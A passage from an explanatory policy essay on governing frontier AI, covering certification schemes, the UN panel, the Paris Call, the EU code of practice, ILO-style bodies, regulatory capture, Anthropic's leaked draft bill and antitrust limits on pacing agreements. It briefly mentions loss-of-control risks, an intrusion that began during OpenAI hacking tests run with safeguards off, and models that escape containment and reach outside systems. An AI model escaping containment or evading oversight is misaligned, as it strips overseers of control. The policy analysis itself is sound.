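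The organisation's staff would study Canada's statute and whether the regulator has the means to enforce it. They would visit Tern only if Canada asked, a service intended mainly for countries too small to build their own inspectorate. If Canada's system fails the assessment, Canada loses its certificate. Certified countries then refuse Canadian AI products and any goods whose supply chain includes Canadian AI. They may also stop selling chips to Canada. Tern loses most of its foreign customers, and so does a Canadian carmaker that designed its cars with Tern's model. Moving to another uncertified country would not help Tern, because the same bans apply there.

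Both designs punish a country for tolerating a company's breach. But the import ban can affect countries that Belfield's agreement cannot, because a country that makes its own chips may still want to sell abroad.

Trager and colleagues also try to solve an old problem with sanctions, which is that punishing another country is costly, so each government prefers to leave it to the others. Under the stricter version of their scheme, a country must write the trade bans into its own law before it can get a certificate. The bans then apply automatically, and a government that wants to spare an offender has to change the rules. The weakness is that if one very large market left, others might follow and the arrangement could unravel. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, think that just a few major players could start it.

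The import ban is also the hardest part to apply. Customs officers cannot tell from inspecting a car which model wrote its software or helped design its brakes. With an open-weight model, there may be no sale to block. The paper acknowledges that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to evolve.

Secrecy is another problem. To set a sensible computing threshold, the organisation has to know roughly how efficient the best training methods are, but a company that has just found a tenfold improvement has a strong reason to keep it secret. The IAEA faces a similar problem when governments share intelligence with it, and handles it by restricting access to a few staff and punishing leaks. Under the proposal, the new organisation would copy these practices, though leading countries are still expected to hold some information back.

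They have two main reasons for not copying the rest of the IAEA. First, the IAEA refers violations to the UN Security Council, where the response depends on politics and could take too long for AI. Second, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, its inspectors verify the declarations of countries without nuclear weapons, whereas an AI agency would have to check the leaders in AI, which have the most secrets to protect.

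Three years later, Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek version of an essay for Foreign Affairs, sees little hope at present of a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of AI. He offers the standards organisation as achievable in the short term. A Bulgarian summary of the essay, Actualno's *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*, says that a summit declaration could create it and that building it would take months. Its standards would ban models that pose serious biological risks, require outside safety assessments, and put recursive self-improvement under strict supervision. Belfield expected his institutions to take years or decades. If Amodei's warning about the next six to twelve months is even roughly right, only a timetable like Trager's is of much use, and the standards would still depend on each country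 passing and enforcing a law.

### What the United Nations has built

The United Nations has the widest membership but has not created an inspectorate for AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva in the week of 6 July 2026, with the panel's preliminary report on the agenda. Chesterman and Hall value the Dialogue because every country has a seat, and they criticise Altman for leaving the UN out of his Financial Times article.

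The panel can assess evidence, and the Dialogue can bring governments, scientists, companies and civil society together to discuss it. Neither can license a training run, enter a data centre, or penalise a company or a country. The Assembly asked the panel for reports that inform policy without prescribing it.

Chesterman and Hall call this a beginning and want an International Artificial Intelligence Agency to follow. It would be much weaker than Belfield's agency, despite the similar name. It would collect evidence, support common standards for testing and for reporting incidents, help governments build up their regulators, and provide a trusted place to share information about risks. It would not license every model. It could start without a universal treaty, with countries such as Britain, France, India, Japan and Singapore, so that the United States and China could not hold up the process.

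That would make the agency easier to found, but nearly all frontier developers would be based outside its member states. Members could still make access to their markets conditional on meeting its standards, as in Trager's design, but Chesterman and Hall do not propose such a condition. They make a good case that voluntary promises cannot replace public authority, but governments would have to add a good deal to the agency they propose before it could bind anyone.

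### Why a company would ask for an inspector

It seems odd for a company to campaign for an authority that could shut down its most valuable work. The charitable explanation, which Altman and Pachocki give themselves, is that inspecting every developer offers a way out of the prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI also proposed its agency in 2023, long before it prepared to go public, and the proposed thresholds would have applied to OpenAI before almost any other developer.

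OpenAI has also backed laws that are much closer to existing than a world agency. In September, it asked Congress for mandatory safety requirements and endorsed four California bills that had already passed the legislature, including one on standards for AI auditors. Lehane admitted that the company had not previously supported some of these bills, and said it had changed its mind because of the recent jump in capabilities.

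Sceptics can reply that OpenAI gives up nothing by supporting an agency that does not exist. It can call for one for years while it carries on training, and the call makes it look responsible. Semafor reports that the June statement about slowing development came as the company filed for its share offering. In October, according to Inc. Russia, Altman complained to his staff that hardly any of the proposals for a speed limit were workable, and said that OpenAI could not risk falling behind. He might say this because competition prevents the company from stopping, or because it has no intention of stopping.

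The kind of body OpenAI asks for would also suit its business. A forum that gives members access to advanced AI would bring customers to the American companies that sell it. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, presents a national standard as the basis for a global framework and a "US-led democratic AI stack", and warns against a patchwork of state laws. One set of rules is cheaper to follow than fifty, but if the common standard is weak and overrides stricter local ones, OpenAI ends up with fewer limits than before.

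Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia make a different complaint, that such regulation would mainly protect the market leaders from competition. OpenAI's proposals exempt small developers, which answers part of this. A challenger would still meet the full burden just as it was catching up. (Zuckerberg and Huang have interests of their own, since Meta is behind the leaders and Nvidia sells chips to everybody.)

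Both explanations are probably partly true, and a government does not need to choose between them. A statute binds a company whatever its reasons for requesting it, provided the company does not write the exceptions. The motives will be clearer when a legislature drafts a law that lets an official stop a training run. Lehane has promised to support serious bills even when OpenAI would have designed them differently. At the end of November, Amodei was still setting out principles for a federal law of this kind, so OpenAI has not yet had to keep that promise on the sort of bill that would be hardest for it to support.

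## The case for a body in which states and companies both take part

In the designs of Belfield and of Trager and colleagues, governments decide and companies comply, though Belfield also lists a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies among his institutions. Supporters of a joint body want states and companies to write the rules together. Companies know how their models work and what they will train next, but only states can fine a company, search its offices or block a release. The Tribune's *Geopolitical conflicts, AI reshape global security; need “institutionalised” public-private cooperation* reports a version of this argument from the World Economic Forum. The forum points out that a handful of companies control the frontier models and the data centres, and that states "are not the custodians of these advanced technologies". It wants standing arrangements between the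 two sides rather than consultations in the middle of a crisis.

The forum's example is a dispute from June 2026, when a directive from the American government forced Anthropic to take its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline a few days before a G7 summit. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic did not think the government's security concern warranted this, and access later resumed. The government could stop both models, which no consortium could have done, but the government and Anthropic apparently had no agreed test for whether the order was sensible. A joint body could decide in advance what counts as a dangerous flaw, who checks for it, and how a developer gets a suspended model back.

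OpenAI's accident in July is the opposite case. Few legislators would have thought to require developers to keep their usual safeguards on during hacking tests. OpenAI's engineers could have thought of it, but nobody had the power to make the company adopt such a rule.

A state can get this knowledge without sharing power. It can hire people from the industry, as Britain's AI Security Institute has done, or order companies to hand over documents. However, hired experts lose touch with unpublished methods within months, and companies that must answer officials' questions need not volunteer what the officials forgot to ask. These limits are a good reason to involve companies in drafting and revising rules, a much weaker reason to give them a vote on adopting those rules, and no reason to let them decide on penalties. Existing arrangements between states and companies differ mainly in which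 of these roles the companies have.

### From Évian to the Paris Call

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who head frontier developers, joined national leaders for a working lunch at the G7 summit in Évian, France, on 17 June. The theme was "ensuring a safe, rapid and effective deployment of artificial intelligence", which leaves open what should happen when safety and speed conflict. SecurityWeek reported that the dispute over Anthropic's models had fed European distrust of American dominance in AI. European governments probably had another reason to want a formal role in such decisions, because Washington had just shown that it could switch off a product their companies used.

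President Emmanuel Macron of France convened the follow-up meeting on 9 November, with about fifty participants at the Élysée Palace or on video. It ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The French presidency's version of the text, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists the Évian meeting as part of its groundwork and cites a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". This is probably the 21 September appeal for stronger human oversight. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, leaders from more than twenty countries made that appeal, and France did not sign it.

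The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states as the first signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies signed with them. The largest are Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, and the others are Hugging Face (the victim of the July intrusion), Mistral AI of France, Cohere of Canada, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil-society groups also supported the text, including LawZero, the safety organisation of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI without explanation.

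The American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, attended the meeting, but the United States did not sign. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China, Google and Meta did not sign either, and xAI is on neither government's list. Representatives of the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, also attended, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). The Call therefore includes two of the three leading developers but not the United States, the government that could make them keep their commitments.

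### What the signatories promised

The declaration sometimes has its signatories "commit" to an action and sometimes only "recognize" a need, and the difference matters a good deal.

| Subject | What signatories commit to | What they only recognise, explore or qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation | A common framework for evaluating models; publication of non-sensitive results in a standard format; disclosure by developers of capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
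| Incident alerts | Information sharing and early warning in general; confidential channels, run by governments, for whistleblowers | The value of timely reports on serious cyber and loss-of-control incidents; whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help |
| Interrupting models | Means for developers to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use | The risk that people remove the safeguards from open-weight models |
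| Liability | Nothing specific | The need for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders |

The shutdown promise is the most concrete, and it covers what happens inside a company, where the July accident began. But someone has to notice a problem before they can shut anything down, and OpenAI was slow to notice the one in July. The words "within their control" also exclude every copy of an open-weight model that others have downloaded.

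In by far the strictest-sounding sentence, the signatories promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognised, under the oversight of those authorities. The European Union already has such standards in law, so the promise adds little there. In the United States, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, federal testing is still voluntary and the authorities have not yet ordered anything, so the promise means little there too.

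Even the published versions differ slightly. The French and Dutch texts call for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification, but the Canadian text omits verification. None of them creates an inspectorate to do the verifying.

The Call also has no deadlines or penalties. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found none in the French presidency's communiqué either. Stanciuc points out that the companies agreed on no shared limits to risk, and reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the text lacks teeth. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for technology law at the University of Ottawa, did not object to its content, but told Global News (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*) that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

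According to ABC Color, the French presidency called this the first declaration to gather companies' commitments to a coordinated international response. That overstates its novelty, since the text cites the promises that companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024. What is new is probably the combination of subjects and that heads of government and chief executives signed one document. For now, signatories who break it risk only their reputations, as with the White House accord of September.

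Governments could still turn parts of it into law. Libnanews reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, intends to make AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, which would bring it before a group that includes both the United States and China. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the Paris meeting that states might monitor models in different ways. If they do, it will be harder to agree on a common framework.

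### The European code, with a statute behind it

The European Union already has a joint arrangement with penalties. Under its AI Act, every company that offers a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks) on the European market must document the model and have a policy for respecting copyright. If a model has "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations, its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

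The Act states these duties briefly, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies the detail. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had independent experts, including Bengio, lead the drafting. Nearly a thousand participants from companies, universities and civil society could comment on successive drafts, and the developers had separate workshops with the experts. Companies influenced the text but had no vote on it.

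The Act also allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025. A company that disliked the draft therefore could not escape the duties by stalling, and it had a reason to tell the experts what would work in practice while they were still drafting. The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025. The Paris Call has no such fallback if its signatories never agree on a common framework.

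A company that signs the code's safety chapter must write a framework for managing four risks in particular: help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over the model. It must send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk and, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators. It must also report serious incidents, with a first report due within two days of learning that a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach.

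A five-day deadline would have changed little in July, because most of the delay came before OpenAI's monitoring flagged the intrusion. The Act's duties also apply to models on the European market, so it is doubtful how far they cover a model that a company meant only for internal use.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI and about twenty others signed the code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code went beyond the Act. The first list of signatories included no leading Chinese developer.

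A company that refuses to sign the code is still bound by the Act. Meta has the same duties as Google, but while Google can point to the code to show the Commission that it meets them, Meta has to use some other adequate means and can expect more requests for information. The Commission has also said that it may take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. These advantages may be why Google signed the European code but not the Paris Call, which offers a signatory little beyond goodwill.

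The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order a developer to reduce a risk and, if necessary, restrict a model or take it off the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

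In early December 2026 these powers were only four months old, too new to judge. Such cases can take the Commission years. It opened proceedings against Musk's social network X under another digital law in December 2023 and imposed its first fine in that case two years later. A frontier model may be obsolete before an investigation that long ends, though the company that built it will still have to pay any fine.

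A company can withdraw from the code, but the Act binds it for as long as it offers models in the EU. The Act's requirements are mostly procedural. Under the code, each signatory proposes its own level of acceptable risk, which the Commission can challenge. The code contains no pacing agreement, so a developer could follow it faithfully and still train its next model as fast as before.

### Whether companies should also vote

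The International Labour Organization (ILO), now a UN agency, has given employers a vote on public rules since it was founded in 1919. Neither the Paris Call nor the European code gives companies such a vote. Each of the ILO's 187 member states may send four voting delegates to a yearly conference: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. The delegates vote as individuals, so an American employers' delegate can oppose the American government.

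The conference adopts treaties, called conventions, on subjects such as child labour or safety at work. Each needs two-thirds of the votes cast. Governments must then put a new convention before their legislatures, normally within a year, but it binds only the states that ratify it. The United States has ratified 14 of more than 190. Like other treaties, conventions apply to companies only through national law.

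If every delegate voted, employers would hold 187 of the 748 votes. Even if they all voted together, they would need 63 more votes to block a convention, equal to about one in six of the governments' delegates. Low turnout and abstentions can give them more power. In 2005 a convention on work in fishing fell just short of the quorum after most of the employers' delegates abstained, and the conference did not adopt a revised version until 2007.

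The arrangement has clear advantages for labour law. Employers know what a rule would cost, and workers know what happens on the factory floor. Because their interests conflict, each has a reason to correct the other's account, and governments can often settle the remaining disagreements. A text that survives this process is likely to be workable and to have supporters in many countries.

The same allocation of seats would work badly for AI, because nearly every country has employers but few have a frontier developer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have to share the single American industry vote, while more than 180 other industry delegates would mostly represent companies that buy AI or build products on top of it. These companies should be heard, but they lack the knowledge that was supposed to justify giving industry a vote.

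It is also unclear who would take the workers' place. Trade unions have members, elections and the ability to strike, but the people an AI accident might harm have no comparable organisation. The developers' staff are perhaps the closest match, since they know the models and many signed the July statement about pacing. But many also hold shares in their employers. Independent researchers and consumer groups could fill some of the seats, though a government or company that chose them could pick friendly ones. If no group could counter the companies' influence, giving them votes would make regulatory capture easier.

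Speed is a further problem. The ILO usually discusses a convention at two yearly conferences before voting on it, and ratification takes longer still. Its convention on violence and harassment at work passed in June 2019 and came into force in June 2021. The frontier developers have been releasing new flagship models every few months.

The ILO's Maritime Labour Convention of 2006 is a better model than its ordinary conventions. It sets working conditions for seafarers, and countries that have ratified it inspect foreign ships in their ports. Ships from countries that have not ratified it get no better treatment, so a shipowner cannot avoid the rules by registering a vessel in one of those countries. For AI, access to a large market could serve the same purpose as access to a port, much as in the design of Trager and colleagues.

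The maritime convention also has a faster way to update its technical rules. A special committee of governments, shipowners and seafarers proposes amendments, and once the ILO's conference approves them, they take effect unless enough ratifying states object. An amendment needs two-thirds of the committee's votes, including at least half the voting power of each group. Shipowners are numerous enough that a few of them cannot stop a change. If only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the industry seats in an AI committee, two of them could block any stricter rule. The companies should probably have the right to propose and comment on technical rules, and governments should be able to adopt rules over the companies' objections.

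The ILO's way of handling complaints would suit AI better than its voting. A trade union or an employers' organisation can formally complain that a state is not observing a convention it has ratified, and if the ILO accepts the complaint, a committee of government, employer and worker members normally examines it. The Paris Call promises whistleblowers a safe channel to governments but does not say what a government must do with their information. A joint body could give developers' staff and independent evaluators a right to have their complaints examined, including complaints that a regulator has ignored a breach. It would then get information from inside the companies without relying on their leaders to pass it on.

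## The case against any such body

Opponents of these plans disagree with one another. Some suspect that the large companies want rules to keep competitors out. Others think the danger is so serious that any agreement the companies would accept would be too weak. Few of their arguments apply equally to a compact among companies, an agency of states, and a joint body.

### Rules that only the leaders can afford

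Regulatory capture, in which rules serve the regulated companies instead of the public, can happen without bribery or even bad faith. Suppose a safety rule costs every developer, large or small, $40 million a year for a testing team, an outside auditor, monitoring and lawyers. Suppose also that each would otherwise keep 15% of its revenue as profit.

| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
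| Yearly revenue | $20 billion | $200 million |
| Profit without the rule | $3 billion | $30 million |
| Cost of the rule as a share of revenue | 0.2% | 20% |
| Result with the rule | Profit of $2.96 billion | Loss of $10 million |

The small developer now has to find a patient investor, sell itself or close. If two such firms close and the large one takes over their customers at the same margin, it earns an extra $60 million, which is more than the rule costs it. If the large firm already had the testing team and the auditor, the rule costs it nothing. A company can therefore sincerely believe in a safety rule and still profit from it.

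The newsletter AI Central applies this argument to the White House accord of September. The six signatories already had the internal controls that the accord asks for, while smaller competitors and open-weight developers would have to build them. The accord also includes a line that such measures "may make sense to codify into laws and regulations". If Congress did so, the leaders would have written rules that they already met. (The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the American competition regulator, shares this suspicion.)

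Companies can also weaken a rule before it passes. In 2024, amendments to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, removed a proposed state regulator and replaced a criminal penalty for lying to the government with a civil one (Fortune, 2024). According to THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024), Anthropic helped influence the revisions, and Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". The governor later vetoed the bill.

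The best reply to the cost argument is to exempt small firms. Anthropic's policy proposal, *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026), would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research and development. A year earlier, in *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, the company suggested a revenue cutoff of around $100 million, so the newer proposal would exempt more small firms.

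The small developer in the example would be exempt until its revenue passed $500 million, when the same $40 million would take more than half of its profit. The framework suggests a common fund to keep evaluators independent. If companies paid into it in proportion to revenue, the fund could also make the burden more even.

The strength of the capture charge also depends on whether a rule burdens the leading companies. The accord requires little that they were not already doing, so the charge fits it well. It applies much less to Amodei's proposed speed limit on self-improvement, because the wait would most hurt the companies with the best models.

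### Weak agreements that crowd out stronger ones

An agreement can do harm even if every company keeps it, because the public may mistake it for a solution. Once the companies have signed, legislators may see less reason to do the hard work of passing a law. If they don't pass one and the agreement later fails, there will be no law to fall back on.

Mowshowitz thinks the risk is grave and supports most of the principles in Amodei's second essay, but he doubts that they would be enforced strongly enough. He argues that a company could game its risk reports, and he asks who would judge whether they were good enough. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and kept its own policy as well. He takes this as a sign that a company will file one document for the law and use another "for real". He also reports that developers have not given embedded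 evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies a similar weakness in a plan that OpenAI published shortly before Anthropic's June framework. The plan's evaluator could not block a model. Most of what the plan needed did not exist yet, and policymakers would have to build much of it.

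Bengio, whose research helped found modern AI, argues that people who put safety first should leave the frontier developers. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter of 8 October to the developers' researchers, Bengio (2026) writes that safety work inside the companies does not slow the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He does not expect sufficient regulation in time, "even while the companies ask for it", and thinks that neither the companies nor the United States or China are prepared to build AI safely. By November, according to CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers* (2026), he wanted companies, governments and staff to stop developing ever more capable systems. Someone who holds this view has little reason to support a pacing agreement that lets development continue more slowly.

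Bengio has an interest here, which he discloses in the letter, because his organisation, LawZero, is recruiting. He also grants that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. If the most cautious staff leave, less cautious colleagues will make the decisions.

Weak agreements can also prepare the way for law. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. Mowshowitz himself values the voluntary risk reports because they often reveal facts that are alarming or that embarrass the companies. The promises of September 2026 also do not seem to have calmed legislators. A month later, Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) described proposals from both parties, including heavy taxes on AI companies and a pause in frontier development.

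The danger is more serious when weak rules legally prevent stronger ones. In American law, a federal statute can do this by overriding state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft AI law in June that would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption made it worse than nothing as written. The same two sponsors followed with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July.

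### The bill that Anthropic took to Congress

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. The bill would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce (the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). Outside evaluators would register with the department and have 72 hours to warn it of any imminent risk. Developers could pay these evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result (CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, 2026).

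Anthropic described the draft as a translation of its June framework into a bill. The two differ in several places.

| Subject | June framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Government standards, perhaps licences; measures to stop companies choosing the most lenient | Evaluators certify themselves |
| Stopping a model | Several options, from orders by an agency to lawsuits | Only Commerce may act, and only through a federal court |
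| Risk that justifies stopping it | A significant risk of catastrophe from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control or automated research | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, from one of the first three |
| Updating the rules | Yearly review of which companies are covered; possibly wider rule-making by an agency | Commerce cannot set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe |
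| State laws | Overridden only by a federal law at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures | Overridden on disclosure, outside evaluation, incident reporting and the suspension of models |

*Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alex Bores, the New York politician behind that state's AI safety law, who concluded that the draft failed Anthropic's test for preemption.

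Critics of Anthropic's draft bill objected most to its procedure for stopping a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that a judge would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not require the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model running. Because the draft would also stop state courts from suspending models over catastrophic risks, he thought it would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it is under existing law.

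Anthropic took the figures of $1 billion and 50 people from California law, which uses them to define the risks that companies must plan for and disclose. The draft instead makes them a condition for stopping a model. Mowshowitz observes that the Hugging Face intrusion fell far short of both figures. The draft's threshold concerns foreseeable risk, not past damage, so Commerce could have argued that a repeat might be far worse. But a judge who owed the department no deference might well have disagreed.

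The draft also has qualified support. Bullock, who works at the Institute for Law & AI, called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He praised it for giving auditors better access to information and employing them continuously. Hashim praises its provisions on security and on models that escape containment. But both criticise the lack of licensing for auditors, and Bullock expects unlicensed auditors to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

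Bullock also suggests a respectable reason for the weak powers: a president could abuse strong ones against a company he disliked. Anthropic had reason to fear this, since the Pentagon banned it in February and the government's June order kept its newest models offline for nearly three weeks. Mowshowitz draws the opposite lesson from the June order. The government can evidently already improvise a way to stop a model, so he would prefer a formal power to stop it first, with a quick court challenge afterwards. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a July bill that goes further and would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down models it considered too dangerous.

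Anthropic answered within days. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. In a longer statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), Cimino defended the court's role as a guard against abuse. He agreed that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power, and that it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds. He also pointed to two additions since the summer: a court could halt a model's use inside the company, and developers would have to report a model that broke out and gained access to outside systems.

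Six weeks after the leak, Amodei asked for much more in his second essay than the draft contained. Criticism may have changed the company's position, or the company may always have wanted more than it thought Congress would pass. Cimino said that the draft left out some of what Anthropic hoped to see in law.

The draft would mainly protect the largest developers from the government. That differs from typical regulatory capture, because the framework's thresholds would spare small competitors its costs. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and such spending helps a company get its own draft to lawmakers. But a bill has to pass in public, and outside lawyers found the worst clauses within a weekend. A private compact could contain similar clauses without anyone outside the companies reading them.

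### No mandate from the public

Even if the companies agreed on strict limits and kept them, they would be deciding how much danger other people must live with and which useful tools those people may not have. Those with no vote in the consortium would include workers who could lose their jobs, people whose hospital could lose its computers to a swarm of AI agents, and patients who might benefit from a drug that a more capable model would help to find. The companies' directors answer to shareholders, and the public could not vote them out for setting the wrong threshold.

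The problem remains even when the companies choose well. In September, Jasper Jackson argued in the newsletter Transformer that OpenAI seemed right to scrap a model called Astra 6.1, but that the decision should not be OpenAI's to make. Bengio told AFP that AI's power must be governed through "institutions, treaties, and democratic safeguards", and that every firm must comply (*‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*, The Straits Times, 2026). So he objects to companies governing themselves, but would welcome an intergovernmental agency with real powers.

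Supporters of a compact can reply that each company already decides what to train and release, usually in private, and that the public has no more say in those decisions than it would have in a joint limit. No law obliges a developer to build the most capable model it can. If the companies published their thresholds and reasons, and a legislature could overrule them at any time, the public would probably have more control than it has now.

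This reply works well while governments are undecided, but it is weaker in the United States, where the president has rejected a slowdown. If the leading developers slowed down together anyway, they would be acting against the policy of an elected government. One company may decline to build something for its own reasons, but an agreement among all the leaders takes the choice away from everyone else. A state agency, or a joint body in which governments have the final vote, largely avoids this problem, at least in the countries that belong to it.

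### Open models and the countries outside

Most countries would not belong to the group that set the limits, at least at first, and most cannot build a frontier model themselves. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, by an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, collects figures on access to computing power (Gomes, 2026). The United States has about three-quarters of the computing performance of the world's large AI chip clusters, and China has about 15%. Only 30 countries have public cloud centres that offer such chips.

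Open-weight models are a way around this shortage. A government or university can download a small one, run it on ordinary servers and adapt it to local needs without sending its data abroad. If an international body restricted such models, these users would have to rent access from a few foreign companies on whatever terms those companies set. Bengio told Transformer (2026) about a related worry, that AI could help create or preserve monopolies, or help politicians keep power against their opponents.

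Gomes also argues that restrictions may not make anyone safer, because users move to places where nobody is watching. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using prohibited AI tools. These examples concern chips and office rules, so they are only indirect evidence about restrictions on open-weight models. His evidence on fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, is more direct. Researchers removed the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model by fine-tuning it through the company's own service, with as few as ten examples and for less than 20 cents.

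The reply is that a closed model's developer can notice such a customer and cut off access, which nobody can do with a downloaded model. In a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio said that his own group relies on open models for safety research and that he likes the way they spread power, but that once such models have dangerous capabilities it is "impossible to prevent bad actors from using them".

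Limits that apply only near the frontier would spare most of the models that poorer countries can run. Gomes notes that small models may fall below the computing threshold in the European AI Act. He treats this as a gap in safety, but it also protects a university with ordinary servers. He does favor an international body, with functions like those of the IAEA, to oversee new chips that can prove what they are running. Models could then circulate while someone checks how people use them. Older chips cannot provide this proof, and he acknowledges that the transition would be difficult.

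A threshold at the frontier resolves the question of open-weight models only briefly, since the best of them trail the closed models by only a few months. If a pacing agreement leaves them out, they soon reach the level where the leaders stopped. If it includes them, countries with no frontier developer lose their cheapest route to advanced AI. Those countries would have little reason to accept this unless they had a say in setting the limit and some guaranteed access to the models that remained closed.

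## Whether competition law lets rivals agree on limits

Unlike a statute, a pacing agreement among companies may violate competition law, which Americans call antitrust law. Competition law assumes that competition gives customers more choice, better products and lower prices. The main American rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would cover almost any business deal. For example, a bakery that promises all its bread to one hotel cannot sell to another. Courts therefore read the section as a ban on unreasonable restraints, and they use two main tests to decide which restraints are unreasonable.

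Some agreements between competitors are automatically illegal, or illegal *per se*. If the three bakeries in a town each agree to bake no more than 500 loaves a day, bread becomes scarcer and more expensive, and a court will not consider their reasons. Price fixing, dividing up customers and "naked" limits on output, meaning limits that are not part of a useful joint project, are all illegal *per se*.

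Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*. If the bakeries share a laboratory that tests flour for mould, the court weighs the arrangement's benefits to competition against its harms. Holland & Knight calls the choice between the two tests decisive for a pacing agreement, because a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement that a court classes as a bare restraint.

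The Department of Justice can bring civil or criminal cases, and a convicted manager can go to prison for up to ten years. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and customers can also sue, and customers who win receive three times their losses. Companies that persuade one enforcer their agreement is harmless could therefore still face cases from the others.

### Why safety is a weak defence

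Developers would answer that they are slowing down for safety. The Supreme Court considered a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer, so clients could not compare prices. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to cut corners, which would endanger the public.

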